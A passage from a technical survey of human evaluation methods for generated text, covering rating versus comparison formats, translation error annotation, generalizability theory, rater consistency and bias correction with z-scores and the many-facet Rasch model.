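| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ordinary disagreement between raters could account for much of the mismatch between ratings and direct choices. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's direct choices with the majority of three others, they gave half credit if only one side called a tie, and agreement was 62.7%. Counted the same way, agreement between ratings and choices is 40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1%. Changing the format therefore seems to have added little to the disagreement within one format. Both figures are low. Ratings and choices gave exactly the same result for 40.6% of the pairs, not far above the 33% or so expected by chance.

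The format did affect which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues used an AI model's ratings to build one improved system and its direct choices to build another. They then measured how much more often each beat a reference model than the unimproved system did:

| How people judged the systems | Gain, system built from ratings | Gain, system built from choices |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choices | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
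| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each format favours the system built with it. The bottom row supports this only weakly, because 0.7 points is about four of the 553 test requests. But a study using only direct choices would have reported a clear winner, while one using only ratings would have reported a tie.

### The faults of comparisons

Some raters favour the text on one side of the screen, especially when they can't decide. Suppose 20% of choices go to the left-hand text regardless of quality. If system A always appears on the left, it wins 60% of comparisons against an equally good system. Randomizing the sides removes this advantage but still makes real differences look smaller. A system that would win 70% of comparisons without the bias wins 66%.

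When a study forbids ties, raters have to find a reason to choose between equally good texts. Suppose system A's text is better in 15 of 100 pairs, system B's is better in 5, and the other 80 pairs are equal. If raters choose at random in the equal pairs, A wins about 55 to 45. If they always choose the longer text in those pairs, and B's texts are longer, B wins 85 to 15. Allowing ties avoids this because raters can mark the 80 pairs as equal.

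Choices can also form a cycle. Suppose one rater ranks three systems A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no system beats both of the others. Researchers often turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. Here the model gives all three systems the same score, so the scores don't show the cycle. Readers can see such cycles if researchers publish the results for every pair.

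Finally, choosing the better of two outputs does not show how much better it is or whether it is good enough to use. The better of two summaries may still be useless. A system could win 60% of comparisons because its prose is slightly smoother and lose the other 40% because it invented facts, and many users would prefer its rival. Preference sliders record some of the difference in quality, but they do not show whether either output is good enough to use.

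### From direct assessment to error marking in translation

Machine translation researchers have tried most of these formats. WMT's organisers began in 2006 with separate scores for fluency and for how much of the meaning each translation kept. In 2008 they switched to ranking, which took less effort and produced better agreement. In 2017 they adopted direct assessment, which Graham and colleagues had proposed in 2013. Raters score each translation on a continuous scale from 0 to 100, which also gives an absolute measure of its quality.

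Direct assessment is quick and doesn't require specialists, but its scores are noisy and depend too much on fluency. Kocmi and colleagues report that in 2023 it ranked the human translation first in only two of eight language pairs. They see this as a failure, although human translations are not always the best.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces the overall impression with a list of errors. Trained experts highlight each error, classify it by type (such as terminology or style) and grade it as major or minor. This is the error-marking scheme that Freitag and colleagues used. A common formula is:

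score = −5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

Under MQM, a paragraph with two major errors and three minor ones scores −13. One twice as long with the same error rate scores −26, so scores are comparable only between translations of the same source or after an adjustment for length. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that MQM can cost up to ten times as much per segment (a sentence or paragraph) as direct assessment.

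Error Span Annotation (ESA) is their compromise. Raters highlight errors and grade them as major or minor but don't classify them. With the errors still visible, they then give the translation an overall score from 0 to 100, which the researchers use to rank the systems. Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 12 English-German systems and a human translation, using bilingual speakers and translators. MQM specialists marked the same material:

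| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per segment | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Correlation between two groups of raters | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Pairs of systems in the same order as in WMT's earlier MQM study | 95% | 95% |
| Damaged translation scored below the original | 86% | 78% |
| Rater marked the damage | 56% | 76% |

ESA was faster and ranked the systems equally well. The difference in agreement is harder to interpret, because the two MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order. One group also marked 0.53 errors per segment and the other 3.37, but they ordered 95% of the pairs of systems in the same way, so the gap seems to be mostly a difference in strictness.

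The last two rows of the table come from a test in which Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of a translation with random words. ESA raters often lowered the score without marking the damage, so their overall scores are more trustworthy than their lists of errors. The study covered only one language pair.

WMT adopted ESA in 2024 and kept it for most of the 2025 campaign, which covered 60 systems. Professional raters judged 15 language pairs, 13 with ESA and two with MQM, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025). The organisers also chose harder texts, which are particularly important for error marking because all translations without a marked error tie for first place. In WMT's earlier MQM data, 31% of translations had no marked errors, whereas only 5% received a perfect 100 under direct assessment.

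For its next campaign, WMT (2026) chose contrastive ESA, in which raters judge several translations of a text at once. The method combines the side-by-side view of a comparison with error marking and an absolute score (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026). WMT also uses the marked errors as the correct answers in a contest for programs that detect translation errors. If raters miss as many errors as in the ESA experiment, a program will lose points for finding real errors that the raters left unmarked.

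### Choosing a format for the criterion

No format was best for every criterion in these experiments, and Steen and Markert also found that the better format depends on the criterion. The choice depends mainly on whether raters can check the answer and whether the study needs a ranking or an absolute level:

| What the study needs | Suitable format |
|---|---|
| Whether the source supports a text, or whether a text includes certain facts | Yes or no for each statement |
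| Where the errors are and how serious they are | Error marking by trained raters |
| Which of several similar systems is clearer | Side-by-side comparison, with ties |
| Which system's writing people prefer | Side-by-side comparison, with ties and strength of preference |
| An order for many very short items | Best-worst choice |
| Whether a text is good enough to use | A scale with a description for every point, or a yes or no against a stated standard |
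| Overall quality of translations, with both a ranking and a level | ESA |

Side-by-side comparison is easier to justify for clarity than for fluency, since Belz and Kow found that it improved agreement on fluency very little. A described scale is a reasonable choice for fluency if raters score it in a separate task and the workload is balanced.

A study that needs both a ranking of systems and a measure of their absolute quality can combine formats. Raters might compare two summaries of a medical leaflet and then say whether a patient could safely rely on each one. If system A wins 70% of the comparisons but only 40% of its summaries are rated safe, a hospital can conclude that A is the better system but that it shouldn't use either.

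## Dividing the variation in ratings among its sources

Scores vary with the text, the rater and the occasion, whatever format a study uses. Generalizability theory is a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of the variation comes from each source. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on psychological and educational testing, a field in which examiners mark essays much as raters score summaries.

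Classical test theory treats each score as a true score plus a single error. Generalizability theory divides that error into parts with different causes, as explained in *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a training module from the US National Council on Measurement in Education.

### Objects, facets and designs

The object of measurement is the thing whose quality the researchers want to know, such as an item or a system. A facet is a condition of the study that could have been different without changing the research question. Raters are a facet because other suitable people could have done the scoring. Occasions (the sessions in which people rate) are another facet. Items are also a facet when the object of measurement is a system.

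In a crossed design, every rater scores every item. In a nested design, each item has its own raters, so raters A and B might score the first summary and C and D the second. Differences in the raters' severity can then look like differences in the summaries' quality, as can also happen when separate panels rate different systems.

Whether a difference counts as error depends on how far the researchers want to generalize. In NCME's example, people write essays on several prompts, and some do better on one prompt than on another. If the aim is to measure how well they write in general, this unevenness is error, and a test with three prompts and two raters has a reliability of 0.74. If only those three prompts matter, the unevenness is part of what the test measures, and the reliability is 0.88. Researchers face the same choice when they evaluate a system that handles some kinds of input better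 than others.

### From a table of ratings to variance components

Suppose three raters score four summaries on a seven-point scale:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Summary 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Summary 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Summary 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Residual. Predict each score by adding the summary's average to the rater's average and subtracting the overall average. For Rater 1 and Summary 1, the prediction is 2 + 5 − 4 = 3. The actual score is 4, which leaves 1. Square all 12 leftovers, add them up to get 8, and divide by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6. The residual variance is 1.33.
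2. Items. The variance of the four summary averages is 2.67. Part of this is leftover residual, which averaging over three raters has cut to a third. The item variance is 2.67 − 1.33/3 = 2.22.
3. Raters. The variance of the three rater averages is 1.00. Each is an average over four summaries, so the rater variance is 1.00 − 1.33/4 = 0.67.

Real differences between the summaries therefore account for 53% of the total variance, differences in severity for 16%, and the residual for 32%.

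The subtraction sometimes gives a negative number, usually because the true component is close to zero. A variance can't be negative, so researchers normally replace the estimate with zero. Estimates from a few raters are also very imprecise. If severity follows a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the variance of 1.00 in step 3 runs from about 0.3 to 40.

These components describe how much raters vary in general. Correcting the scores of a particular harsh rater is a separate task.

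### One coefficient for ranking, another for absolute scores

Once researchers have the components, they can calculate how reliable an average over R raters would be. There are two coefficients, because severity matters for some purposes and not for others:

reliability for ranking = item variance / (item variance + residual variance / R)

reliability for absolute scores = item variance / (item variance + rater variance / R + residual variance / R)

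The first is the generalizability coefficient and the second the index of dependability. Suppose the item variance is 0.5, the rater variance 0.2 and the residual variance 0.6:

| Raters per item | Ranking | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.45 | 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 | 0.5 / 0.77 = 0.65 |

With one rater, these are the two versions of the intraclass correlation, the first excluding rater variance and the second including it. With three raters, a reliability of 0.71 means that the average ratings from a second panel of three from the same pool would correlate with the first panel's at about 0.71.

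Rater variance drops out of the ranking formula only when the same raters score every item. If each item has its own three raters, an item can rank low because its raters were harsh, and the reliability of the ranking also falls to 0.65. Researchers can use both formulas to plan how many raters a later study needs.

### What the residual hides

In the table of summaries, Rater 1 gave Summary 1 a point more than the averages predict. The rater may like the summary's style and would score it the same way next month, or the extra point may have been a slip. In the model of a single score, such a preference would be a rater-by-item effect, and a slip would be part of the random remainder. With only one rating per rater and item, the residual includes both, and no calculation can separate them.

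A study that samples only one condition of a facet, here a single occasion, can't estimate that facet's effect. NCME calls this "the problem of one." It also arises when the raters are language models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from several providers scored the same texts. Stable differences between providers made up 33.4% of the variance. The residual made up 32.2% and, according to the paper, contains both noise and systematic differences in how particular models interpret particular texts.

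The solution is to have raters score some of the items again. Severity, the text and the rater's lasting opinion of it are the same both times, so the two scores differ only by random error, provided that the rater's overall standard has not shifted. The difference between two independent errors has twice the variance of one, which gives:

random variance = average squared difference between the two scores / 2

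If the average squared difference in the example above is 0.4, the random variance is 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 of the residual is the stable rater-by-item effect.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein popularized a similar division in *Noise* (2021), a book about inconsistent judgements by professionals such as judges and insurance underwriters. Their terms match the components as follows:

| Component | Term in *Noise* | Variance in the example |
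|---|---|---|
| Rater severity | Level noise | 0.2 |
| Stable rater-by-item effect | Stable pattern noise | 0.4 |
| Random remainder | Occasion noise | 0.2 |

They count occasion noise as part of pattern noise, so their "pattern noise" without the word "stable" corresponds to the whole residual of 0.6.

How much of the disagreement is random and how much is stable affects what researchers should do next. If the same three people rate everything a second time, only the random part shrinks, and reliability for ranking rises from 0.71 to 0.75. Adding three new people instead would raise it to 0.83 with the same number of ratings, because averaging over more people also reduces the effect of each person's stable preferences. A large stable part is a reason to look for raters' private rules and gaps in the guideline, although it may also reflect legitimate differences of opinion.

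The components also predict how test-retest consistency compares with agreement between raters. In the example, one rater's two sets of scores would correlate at (0.5 + 0.4) / 1.1 = 0.82, and two different raters' scores at 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.45. The gap comes from the stable rater-by-item effect.

### How consistent are raters with themselves?

Few researchers measure test-retest consistency. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the main archive of language-processing research, which holds more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported it. More than half of those were about machine translation. Many papers in the archive involve no raters, so the true rate among rating studies is higher. But in interviews for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), very few practitioners said they measured it. One of them argued that it matters most for subjective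 tasks, because people's understanding of a criterion changes as they work.

Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which crowdworkers labelled 50 short texts for each of four tasks and labelled them again two weeks later. Of the 30 people who began, 16 finished both rounds of every task. Overall, they gave the same answer as before 74.2% of the time and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time.

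These two figures allow a rough version of the split described above. Two different raters disagreed on 33.3% of answers, and a single rater disagreed with their own earlier answers on 25.8%. If the two rounds were independent, random error accounts for 25.8 / 33.3, or 77%, of the disagreement between raters. The last column gives the result of this calculation for each task:

| Task | Agreement between raters | Agreement with own earlier answer | Random share of disagreement |
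|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |

So most of the apparent disagreement between raters came from individual raters being inconsistent with themselves. A few careless raters can't explain this, because individual consistency ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%. But the researchers deliberately picked texts on which earlier raters had disagreed, and none of the tasks involved evaluating generated text. Consistency would probably be higher on ordinary items, and the share of disagreement due to random inconsistency could be different.

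Abercrombie and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of agreement reveal why people disagree. If raters disagree with one another but are consistent with themselves, the item may be subjective. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, it may be ambiguous or difficult. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their agreement was low (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks), and the categories did not explain the raters' agreement figures. Repeated ratings can show how much disagreement is stable, but finding the reasons for it requires other evidence, such as raters' written explanations.

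Memory can make raters look more consistent than they are. If raters in this experiment had remembered and repeated 30% of their earlier answers, their measured consistency would have been 82% instead of 74%, and the random share of the disagreement would have appeared to be 54% instead of 77%. Raters are likely to remember their answers when the interval between the two ratings is short. Of the 56 papers, 15 did not make the interval clear, and most of the others had raters repeat the items in the same session.

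Studies have found that raters become less consistent as the interval between repeat ratings grows. Li and colleagues found this in 2010 with intervals of one week, two weeks and a month, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad found it with intervals from a few minutes to a few days. Some of the drop may come from fading memory and some from real changes in raters' standards, so a very long interval can make raters look less consistent than they are.

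Disguising the repeated items helps. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study in which people rated pairs of model responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This test is lenient, because two ratings chosen at random from a five-point scale fall within one point of each other 52% of the time.

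### Repeated ratings of films and stories

Recommender systems predict what films or products a person will like, and their developers usually treat a user's rating as the truth about that user's taste. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, asked people to rate the same films more than once. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between a person's ratings of the same film was 0.56 to 0.82 stars on a five-star scale. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize*, found the same inconsistency in a controlled experiment and recommended describing a user's opinion as a range of probable ratings instead of a single number.

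This noise can change which system looks best. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) compares the errors of three recommender systems in each round of repeated ratings. One system could rank best or worst depending on the round, even though the users and films were the same. Film raters follow no guideline, so their ratings are more like overall preference ratings of text than checks for unsupported statements.

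Even an expert can be inconsistent when repeating the same task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story, then repeated the task twice, with five weeks to ten months between rounds. The expert placed the segment boundaries fairly consistently, with an average kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 depending on the myth, but applied the labels much less consistently, at 0.17 to 0.29, despite having invented them. The study covers only one person, and the instructions named the labels without defining them, but it shows that a single consistency figure can hide large differences between parts of a task.

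For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, two raters scored 250 texts a second time. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, which was higher than either rater's correlation with their own first scores. Under the model above, this could not happen if the amount of random error and the raters' standards had stayed the same, because one rater's two sets of scores share everything that two raters' scores share, plus that rater's own preferences. The raters may have worked more carefully the second time, or both may have moved towards the same interpretation of "subjective". Treating the whole change as occasion noise would hide these possibilities.

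### Where the variation came from in three studies

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, applied generalizability theory to generated text, though of an unusual kind. Eight language models expressed the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers scored every output from 1 to 5, for a total of 6,960 ratings. Leaving aside differences between the systems, the variance divided as follows:

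| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Rater severity | 29.1% |
| Rater-by-sentence effect | 22.9% |
| Differences between sentences | 7.3% |
| Residual | 32.6% |
| Other interactions | 8.1% |

By a separate measure that included the systems, the choice of system accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in scores.

The ranking was unreliable because the raters preferred different systems. Removing one rater changed the winner in two cases out of three, and one model ranked anywhere from first to last. The raters also differed in severity, with one averaging 4.35 and another 2.86, but this did not affect the ranking because every rater scored every system.

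The usual statistical test compares the gap between two systems with how much that gap varies from sentence to sentence. By this test, 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed significantly. But the test treats these three raters as the only people whose opinions matter. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated them as a sample from a larger pool, none of the 28 differences was significant.

The estimated reliability of the ranking is only 0.336, and even this is too high because it treats the whole spread of the eight system averages as real differences in quality. The averages have a variance of about 0.014, but the raters' conflicting preferences and the residual noise alone would be expected to produce about 0.023. Subtracting this noise, as in the example with four summaries, gives a negative number, so the estimated reliability is zero. That doesn't prove the systems are equally good, because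 three raters are too few to detect small differences.

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) found low reliability among much better-prepared raters. The 63 raters had backgrounds in mathematics, had passed a certification exam and attended a calibration meeting every two weeks. They scored videos of American mathematics lessons on aspects of teaching such as the quality of explanations. The generalizability coefficient across all the criteria was 0.114.

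The scores here were meant to measure the teacher, so the error included differences between a teacher's lessons as well as disagreement between raters. A teacher may, for example, explain fractions well on Monday and geometry badly on Tuesday. Different raters' scores for the same lesson correlated at 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the criterion, so their agreement was low but not as close to zero as the figure might suggest.

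Hardy also trained language models on these ratings. For the quality of explanations, the models' scores correlated with a human rater's at 0.46, compared with 0.27 between two humans. Judged by correlation alone, the models would look better than human raters, but their generalizability for this criterion was 0.00, compared with 0.15 for the humans. The models had apparently learned features of individual lessons that go with high scores, but not lasting differences between teachers.

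An older application, *Identifying Sources of Disagreement* (Bayerl and Paul, 2007), reanalysed agreement figures from a study in which four teams transcribed speech sounds. The level of detail required accounted for 34% of the variance in agreement, the type of consonant for 26%, and the choice of team for only 0.4%. Agreement was 89% for broad transcription and 64% for detailed transcription. Bayerl and Paul recommended broad transcription and extra training on the difficult consonants.

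They also concluded that individual quirks had not caused the disagreement, but their data cannot establish this because they analysed agreement percentages, not the transcriptions. A small team component shows that the four teams had similar levels of agreement, but two people in every team could still have differed consistently from each other.

### Bias that every rater shares

All of these methods compare ratings with other ratings, so if every rater in the pool scores every text one point too high, no variance component changes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, compares this to a thermometer whose readings are reliable but wrong because they are always two degrees too high.

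A shared bias that affects only some texts is harder to notice, because it adds to the item variance and makes the ratings look more reliable. In the earlier example, with an item variance of 0.5 and three raters, suppose that half of the texts sound confident, that every rater scores those texts one point too high, and that confidence is unrelated to quality. The bias adds 0.25 to the item variance. This raises the reliability of the ranking from 0.71 to 0.79, but the share of the variation in average scores that reflects quality falls from 71% to 53%.

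*Noise* contains a formula that keeps the two problems apart:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

For absolute scores from three raters in the original example, noise² is (0.2 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.27. If all raters score one point too high, bias² is 1. An unlimited number of raters would reduce the total error only from 1.27 to 1.

Test-retest consistency doesn't reveal shared bias either. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) had people and a language model each judge twice how much the cited works had contributed to 50 research papers. The model was more consistent than the people, but the paper warns that a consistent model may be repeating the same bias each time.

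A bias shows up in the components only when some raters don't share it. In the emoji study, one rater's scores rose by 0.33 points for each extra emoji and another's by 0.09, while the third rater's did not rise. Because the systems differed in how many emojis they used, the raters' different responses to emojis helped produce the conflicting preferences that Sadab and Sakhawat measured. If all three raters had liked long outputs equally, the systems that wrote more would have scored higher, and the scores would have seemed reliable.

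Researchers need evidence from outside the pool of raters to find a bias that all the raters share. The most direct source is gold items, which have known answers. If a researcher plants 50 factual errors in summaries and the raters miss 30% of them on average, that miss rate measures the shared bias, at least for errors of the kind planted. Gold items can't measure shared bias on criteria with no known answer, such as how enjoyable a story is.

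A different pool of raters can help with those criteria. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the crowdworkers' trust in assertive responses appeared misplaced only when the researchers checked some responses themselves. However, comparing two pools reveals only the biases they don't share, and a difference between their ratings doesn't by itself show which pool is right.

Researchers can also compare the ratings with how well the text serves its readers. To check ratings of a summary's coverage, they could give readers only the summary and then ask them about the story's main points. If readers of the highest-rated summaries answer no better than readers of the lowest-rated ones, the raters were probably responding to something other than coverage, even if they agreed closely with one another.

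## Estimating each rater's bias and correcting scores

When raters differ instead of sharing a bias, researchers can estimate each rater's habits from the ratings and adjust the scores. Even experienced professionals differ enough to need this adjustment. Freitag and colleagues gave every translator about the same amount of work and the same number of segments from each system, so the translators' overall scores should have been similar. But the scores varied by up to 20% around the mean for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English.

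### Z-scores

The simplest correction replaces each score with a z-score, its distance from the rater's own average in standard deviations:

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

Suppose a lenient rater scores three summaries 5, 6 and 7, and a harsh rater scores the same summaries 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation turns both sets of scores into −1, 0 and 1, which removes the difference in severity. Dividing by the standard deviation also helps with raters who use only a narrow part of the scale.

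The correction can go wrong when raters score different texts. In this example, the two raters are equally strict, but Rater 1 happened to receive better summaries:

| | Summaries | Scores | Mean | Z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | three from system A | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Rater 2 | three from system B | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | −1, 0, 1 |

System A's real two-point lead has vanished. Two equally good summaries that both scored 4 now have z-scores of −1 and 1.

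One unusual text can shift the z-scores of the others in its batch. In an example from Knowles, a translation that scores 50 in a batch scored 25, 50, 50 and 75 has a z-score of 0. If the batch includes a deliberately damaged translation and the scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the z-score for 50 rises to 0.39. If it includes a human translation and the scores are 25, 50, 75 and 100, the z-score for 50 falls to −0.39. WMT's organisers included these quality-check translations when they calculated each rater's mean, but excluded them from the systems' averages.

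Researchers can avoid the problem by having each rater score every system's answer to the same question. They can then subtract the rater's average for that question, which removes the rater's severity and the question's difficulty but keeps the differences between systems. *ELQA* (2022), a study of answers to questions about English, points out that ordinary z-scores ignore which answers belong to the same question. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because z-scores help most in studies that don't follow the rest of their design advice.

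### Calibrating raters on shared texts

Another solution is to calculate each rater's mean and standard deviation from texts that everyone has scored. If Raters 1 and 2 both averaged 4 on a shared set, with a standard deviation of 1, system A's summaries would have an average z-score of 1 and system B's −1, which would preserve A's two-point lead.

Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied shared sets of about 100 segments that WMT's raters scored in 2022 for six language pairs. The shared set made up 11% of the work of the typical English–Japanese rater, who scored 800 other segments, and 3% for the typical English–Chinese rater, who scored 3,600 others. Raters mostly kept the same scoring habits in their other work, so a shared set can reveal those habits early.

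Raters also differed on the shared sets in ways that z-scores can't remove. One rater used only the scores from 83 to 87 on a scale of 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Standardizing would turn a one-point movement of the slider into a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which would count as a large difference in quality.

Raters also disagreed about which translations were better. For English–Japanese, the median correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.27. This calibration doesn't change that correlation, because it only shifts and stretches each rater's scores.

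### The many-facet Rasch model

A statistical model can estimate the raters' severity and the texts' quality together, but some models estimate only severity. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, models each rating as an overall average plus an offset for the rater and a residual. The residual includes the quality of the material being scored, so a rater who received better material can still look lenient.

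The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, has a separate term for each text's quality. Its "facets" are the things that affect a score, such as the rater and the criterion. For a text *n*, criterion *i*, rater *r* and score *k*:

log[P(score = k) / P(score = k − 1)] = θ(n) − δ(i) − ρ(r) − τ(k)

The left side is the log-odds of score *k* over the next lower score. On the right, θ is the text's quality, δ is the criterion's difficulty (how hard it is to score well on), ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is the threshold for moving up to score *k*. All four are measured in logits.

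Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.3, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.2. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds are 1.5 − 0.3 − 0 − 0.2 = 1, so a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 3. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0, so the two scores are equally likely.

Software searches for the values that make the observed scores most probable. It needs a fixed zero, because adding 1 to every text's quality and every rater's severity would leave the predictions unchanged. Researchers often set the average severity to zero, so the model measures how harsh a rater is compared with the others and can't detect harshness they all share.

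If the model gives each rater their own thresholds, widely spaced thresholds also reveal a rater who clusters scores in the middle. On a three-point scale, a rater with thresholds at −2 and 2 gives an average text the middle score 79% of the time, compared with 45% for a rater with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish correctly link clustering to wide spacing in one passage but mistakenly link it to narrow spacing in another.

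Two statistics, infit and outfit, measure how well a rater's scores match the model's predictions. Outfit is the average squared difference between actual and predicted scores, with each difference measured in the standard deviations the model expects. Infit is a weighted version that is less sensitive to a single surprising score. Both should be near 1. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the conventional range of 0.5 to 1.5. A higher value means the rater is erratic or follows a rule that the others don't. A lower value means the scores are suspiciously predictable, perhaps because the rater gives a text the same score on every criterion.

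### Why raters must overlap

The Rasch model needs shared texts for the same reason that z-scores do. If two groups of raters score no texts in common, the model would fit the scores equally well if we added 1 to the severity of every rater in one group and to the quality of every text they scored.

Shared texts remove this ambiguity, but a precise estimate requires more than a few. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of one point, the estimated difference in severity between two raters is typically off by 1.4 points when they share one text and by 0.2 points when they share 50. Two raters who share no texts can be compared through a third. If Rater 2 shares 50 texts with Rater 1 and another 50 with Rater 3, the typical error in comparing Raters 1 and 3 is about 0.3 points.

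### Did OpenAI's models really change places?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the Rasch model for their adjusted ranking of the OpenAI summaries, which 15 raters had scored on four criteria. They counted the human writers and the baseline as systems, for a total of 19. Agreement was modest, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 for coherence and 0.50 for factual accuracy, partly because many raters gave mostly 7s. Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also clustered scores in the middle of the scale.

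The adjustment moved two models trained with human feedback above T5. However, the researchers fitted a separate Rasch model to each system's ratings, and each fit has its own zero point. They don't explain how they put the 19 sets of estimates on one scale.

Fitting each system separately could bring back the error that the correction was meant to remove. Suppose each fit sets the average severity of that system's raters to zero. Compared with the whole pool, system A's two raters have severities of 0.5 and 1.5, and system B's have −1.5 and −0.5. Both fits would give severities of −0.5 and 0.5. System A's quality would come out 1 logit too low and system B's 1 logit too high, because each fit compares raters only with others who scored the same system.

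There are two more reasons to doubt that the correction for severity explains the new ranking. First, a model the researchers fitted without rater terms had already moved one of the human-feedback models from third to second among the trained models. Second, they report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, in which case differences in severity should largely have cancelled out of the raw ranking. But the data can't have been that complete for every article, since 6,312 ratings of 639 articles average about ten per article. A table of how many of each system's summaries each rater scored would show how much severity could have affected the raw ranking.

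The researchers tried a joint model with a term for each system but could not estimate it. This may be because each summary belongs to only one system, so raising a system's term and lowering the estimated quality of all its summaries by the same amount would leave the predictions unchanged. A joint model doesn't need system terms, because researchers can estimate the quality of all the summaries together and then average the estimates for each system.

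Cong and colleagues fitted a joint model of this kind to SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored the summaries on four criteria. The model used the same severities and thresholds for every system, which puts the quality estimates on one scale, but the estimates still depend on who did the rating. When the researchers used only the experts' scores, the correlation between the human quality estimates and those from a panel of language models rose from 0.41 to 0.69. The crowdworkers may have been noisier than the experts or judged quality differently, and adjusting for severity fixes neither problem. Even after the adjustment, individual human scores typically differed from the joint model's predictions by 0.89 points on a five-point scale.

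### When the steps of a scale are out of order

The Rasch model can also reveal faults in a scale that agreement figures don't show. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments. The comments came from a hate speech dataset and were not generated text. One question asked whether the comment called for violence, with five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

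When a scale works well, each threshold is higher than the one before, so every answer is the most likely one for some range of comments. For the questions about violence, dehumanization and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, so at least one answer was never the most likely, however hateful the comment. For example, raters might jump from "disagree" to "strongly agree" and rarely use the answers in between.

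Raters can still agree closely if they all make the same jump. On a separate set of 70 comments, Sachdeva and Boudol calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 for violence, 0.72 for dehumanization and 0.55 for genocide. Many researchers would accept the first two values, but the scores from 1 to 5 would still look more finely graded than the raters' judgments were.

Thresholds may be out of order because raters misunderstood the answers or because few comments call for violence only mildly. In either case, researchers can merge answers that raters hardly distinguish. The dataset's creators had already reduced all three questions to two answers for human raters.

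### What one severity figure leaves out

A single severity figure for each rater doesn't include rater-by-item effects. Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether each model's severity changed with the group that a comment targeted, such as Muslims or gay people. It changed significantly in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. Subtracting one severity figure from all of a model's scores would leave these biases in place. Researchers can add terms for them if the raters have scored enough texts of each type.

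A rater's severity can also change during a session, but the standard Rasch model assumes that it stays constant and that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes these assumptions. Its model lets a score depend on the quality of what the rater judged just before, which could capture contrast effects. It also lets a rater's ability to tell good from bad change gradually, as it might with practice or fatigue. The model was demonstrated on ratings of smells and of health professionals' performance, so its value for generated text is untested. Researchers who want to use such a model need to record the order in which each rater judged the texts.

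### Correcting yes-or-no judgements and other categories

When raters sort texts into categories, they can make different kinds of mistake. One may raise too many false alarms and another may miss too many errors. Dawid and Skene's model, published in 1979, describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true category. Here are the matrices for two raters who check summaries for factual errors:

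| The summary has | Rater 1 flags it | Rater 1 passes it | Rater 2 flags it | Rater 2 passes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error | 90% | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| No error | 20% | 80% | 2% | 98% |

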